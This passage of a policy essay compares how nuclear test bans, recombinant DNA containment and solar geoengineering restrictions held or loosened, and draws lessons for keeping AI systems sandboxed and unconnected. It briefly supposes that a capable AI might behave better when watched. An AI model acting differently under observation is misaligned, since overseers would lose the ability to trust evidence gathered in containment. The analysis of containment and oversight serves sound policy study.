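In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, although it was at first unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Russia has said it would test if the United States did. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports a UN warning that any new test could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

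Stewardship has given officials a reason not to use explosions in carrying out the order. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in May 2026 that the country did not need explosive tests (Salem (2026), in *Wright*). TASS quotes him as telling senators that the laboratory heads and the commander of American nuclear forces had again certified the arsenal on the basis of non-explosive tests. But Wright added that a president might want a nuclear test for other reasons. An explosion might intimidate a rival, which simulation can't do even if it shows that a warhead would work.

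Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, does not accept that simulation is enough. On November 20, 2026, he was still urging the United States to resume nuclear testing to find out how well modern technology would hold up (Bolt 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*). His argument resembles the one for connecting AI test sandboxes to the internet, since in both cases the simulation may leave out what matters.

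The nuclear test ban also favours the United States, which has the most test data. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. A rule against connecting AI would do less to protect the American lead, because American companies earn so much from connected agents.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on the purpose of each technology. A warhead can deter an enemy for decades without exploding, so governments could give up test explosions and keep the deterrent, but an AI agent has to act to do its job. The simulations that replaced nuclear tests also draw on data from about a thousand American explosions, so they came only after a long period in which testing was not confined to the laboratory.

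### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading American researchers asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions scaled to the risk. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the pause was always meant to be temporary and that the scientists themselves were the most determined to end it. This was a rule for testing under containment, and few of those present would have accepted a permanent one.

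The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one with airlocks (P4). For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. The guidelines prohibited deliberate release into the environment.

The NIH had no police powers, but it paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost research grants and his post as head of a department division. The threat of losing grants would not work on frontier AI developers, because their money comes from investors and customers.

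#### Why companies complied

Companies without federal grants did not have to follow the guidelines, but most said they would. Congress was considering several bills to regulate the research, and a visible breach would have helped them pass. Some cities also made the guidelines binding on everyone, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977.

Companies also lost few sales by complying. Bacteria can make human insulin in a steel tank, so a company can sell the insulin without releasing the bacteria. Before producing insulin on a large scale, Eli Lilly asked the NIH for permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on cultures, although no federal law required it to.

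An AI system at level 2, where humans read the outputs, works much like the insulin tank. A protein design, for example, can leave the sandbox while the system stays inside. An agent that issues refunds can't be sold this way, because the customer is paying for it to act outside the sandbox.

#### How the rules loosened

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Researchers had handled altered bacteria for years without any known illness, and experiments designed to measure the danger had found less than many had feared. The NIH thus relaxed the rules because of evidence gathered under containment, as Chalmers wanted for AI. Such evidence may be less reliable for AI, because a capable system, unlike bacteria, might behave better because it is being watched.

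The ban on release lasted about eleven years. In 1987 the company Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed altered bacteria on strawberry plants in California, in the first authorised outdoor trial. The Environmental Protection Agency had earlier given the company a small fine for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission, but still allowed the trial.

The European Union wrote the boundary between laboratory and environment into law in 1990. One directive covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms and sets four classes of risk, with stricter containment for each higher class. A separate directive covers deliberate release, which needs a regulator's consent based on a risk assessment. Developers are supposed to reduce containment in steps, taking each one only if the results of the last support it. An AI law could separate levels 1 and 2 from levels 3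 to 5 in the same way, and require consent for each further level of connection.

The European rules on genetically modified organisms have lasted for more than 35 years, but they have restricted farmers who wanted to grow modified crops. Only one such crop, a type of maize, is grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. The rules have restricted companies that use modified organisms in tanks to make medicines much less.

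A genetically modified crop that escapes containment can remain detectable for years. In 2006, about five years after field trials of an experimental rice had ended, the American government announced that the rice had reached the commercial supply. Buyers could detect it by testing the grain. Exports suffered, and Bayer, which had bought the rice's developer after the trials, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Someone who receives an email has no comparable way to test whether an AI system sent it without permission.

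Rules based on professional disapproval also fail when someone outside the profession's influence wants to break them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that Asilomar did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, which a Chinese researcher announced in 2018. AI researchers who met at the same site in 2017 agreed on principles but adopted no concrete measures to contain the risk.

### Solar geoengineering

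The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. Scientists have modelled it for decades and can check their models against volcanic eruptions, which have a similar effect. Outdoor experiments are far more controversial. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says the subject has been "pretty taboo for a long time" because people saw it as a way to deter cuts in emissions.

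Researchers at Harvard planned to release up to two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

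No law prohibited the experiment, and two kilograms of particles would not have changed the climate. Opponents worried about where it would lead. The case is a useful precedent for defending a boundary because people objected before anyone had a product to lose. That is no longer possible for AI, because companies have been selling connected systems for years.

#### Private releases, money and bans

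A start-up called Make Sunsets paid less attention to the taboo. In 2022 its founder launched two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The balloons had no measuring equipment, so nobody knows whether they reached the stratosphere. The public learned of the launches from him. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, but the company kept launching balloons in the United States and sold "cooling credits".

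Small geoengineering releases are easy to hide, but anyone trying to cool the planet would need a fleet of aircraft flying for years. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. The need for a large operation offers less protection in the case of AI, because a system's connection to the outside world can cause serious damage even when it is too small to notice.

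More money is now available for taking solar geoengineering research beyond models. In 2025 ARIA, the British research agency, committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders held a closed meeting there that year. Hiar's *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (2026) reports that a former Trump adviser suggested the research might also prolong the use of fossil fuels for a time. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage and that governance is lagging.

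Legal bans on geoengineering are spreading too. Tennessee passed one in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law carries a prison sentence of up to five years. Conspiracy theories about aircraft trails helped build support for such bills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues that research bans keep scientists from revealing the technology's faults as well as its benefits. For different reasons, campaigners for an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement also want governments to ban outdoor experiments, but they would still allow ordinary climate research.

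Restrictions on geoengineering have hardly been tested by commercial pressure. Its only customers are a few buyers of cooling credits, so most of those who refrain from it lose only research data. Governments may find it harder to refrain if the climate gets much worse.

### What made the rules last

| Technology | Who had to obey | What a breach looks like | Who can see it | Cost of obeying | How long the rule lasted |
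|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Nuclear states, mostly through their own promises | An underground explosion | Monitoring stations worldwide, above about 500 tonnes | Billions of dollars a year for simulation and experiments | The five recognised powers have declared no test since 1996 |
| Recombinant DNA | Grant holders in the US; everyone in the EU | An unapproved experiment or an organism outside the laboratory | Colleagues, inspectors and anyone who tests for the DNA | Delays and laboratory equipment, but few lost medicines | About 11 years for the US ban on release; since 1990 for the EU's rules |
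| Solar geoengineering | Few people by law; researchers through social pressure | A balloon or aircraft releasing particles | Often nobody if small; satellites if very large | Missing research data and almost no lost sales | No large-scale use yet; private releases since 2022 |
| AI connection | Nobody in general; permits cover some machines | A system with a link nobody approved | Staff, and inspectors who can read network records | Sales of agents and driverless services, and military uses | No general rule; company limits have lasted from weeks to about two and a half years |

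Whether a rule was legally binding explains little of this record. The test ban has largely held without ever entering into force, and American biotechnology companies followed guidelines that did not bind them, while the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had ratified. What people had to give up by complying explains more. The rules lasted where people could keep most of what they wanted from the technology, or did not yet want much from it, and loosened when somebody had a product that worked only outdoors, such as a crop.

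These three cases make a rule of testing before release look much more realistic than permanent confinement. Biologists accepted containment because it was a stage on the way to using their discoveries, and driverless car companies accept permits for the same reason. Three cases can't prove the point, though, especially since all of them are technologies that somebody managed to restrict.

### Do major powers need a substitute?

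Emery‑Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to stop developing an important weapon unless they already had a substitute for it.

The arms control treaties that look like exceptions restricted weapons that seemed to offer little advantage at the time. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the user's own side, and nuclear weapons already offered a better deterrent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people then thought they would be useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once they began to look workable.

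This claim is hard to disprove because, when a restriction holds, somebody can usually say afterwards that the technology was not powerful or that a substitute existed. The history of nuclear testing is a better check, since states have tried to stop testing both with and without a substitute for it.

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused all their nuclear tests with no substitute for them. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests as a substitute for atmospheric ones, and its three original parties have kept to it. The pause in all testing that began in the 1990s, with simulation as the substitute, has also lasted.

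The timing does not fit the claim neatly. Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, about a year before Clinton ordered the stewardship programme, and the laboratories needed many more years to build the programme's best computers and lasers. Testing therefore stopped while its substitute was still only promised. The Cold War had also just ended, so the US government saw less need for new warheads, and this reduced threat may have mattered as much as simulation.

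The United States also kept developing the weapons themselves. Its laboratories are running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, according to the Congressional Research Service. The test ban therefore isn't a counterexample to the claim, because it removed only one method of developing the weapons.

Some AI work can be done without connecting the system to the outside world. For example, developers can test it on copies of websites, and scientists can carry out experiments by hand. But connection has no obvious substitute in military uses that depend on speed or numbers, such as drone swarms or defence against an attacker's AI agents.

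Governments could pay to develop better sandboxes, as the United States did with simulations for nuclear testing, and share them with rivals, as it did with France. A joint programme to build realistic sandboxes would give China and the United States a reason to test AI systems before release, but not to keep a useful military system confined after it had passed.

Leaving an AI agreement would also be much faster than resuming nuclear testing. The United States allows itself up to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test, while a military could reconnect a confined AI system in an afternoon. This speed makes confinement less risky to try, because a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once. But a rival that cheats secretly could gain an advantage before anyone responds.
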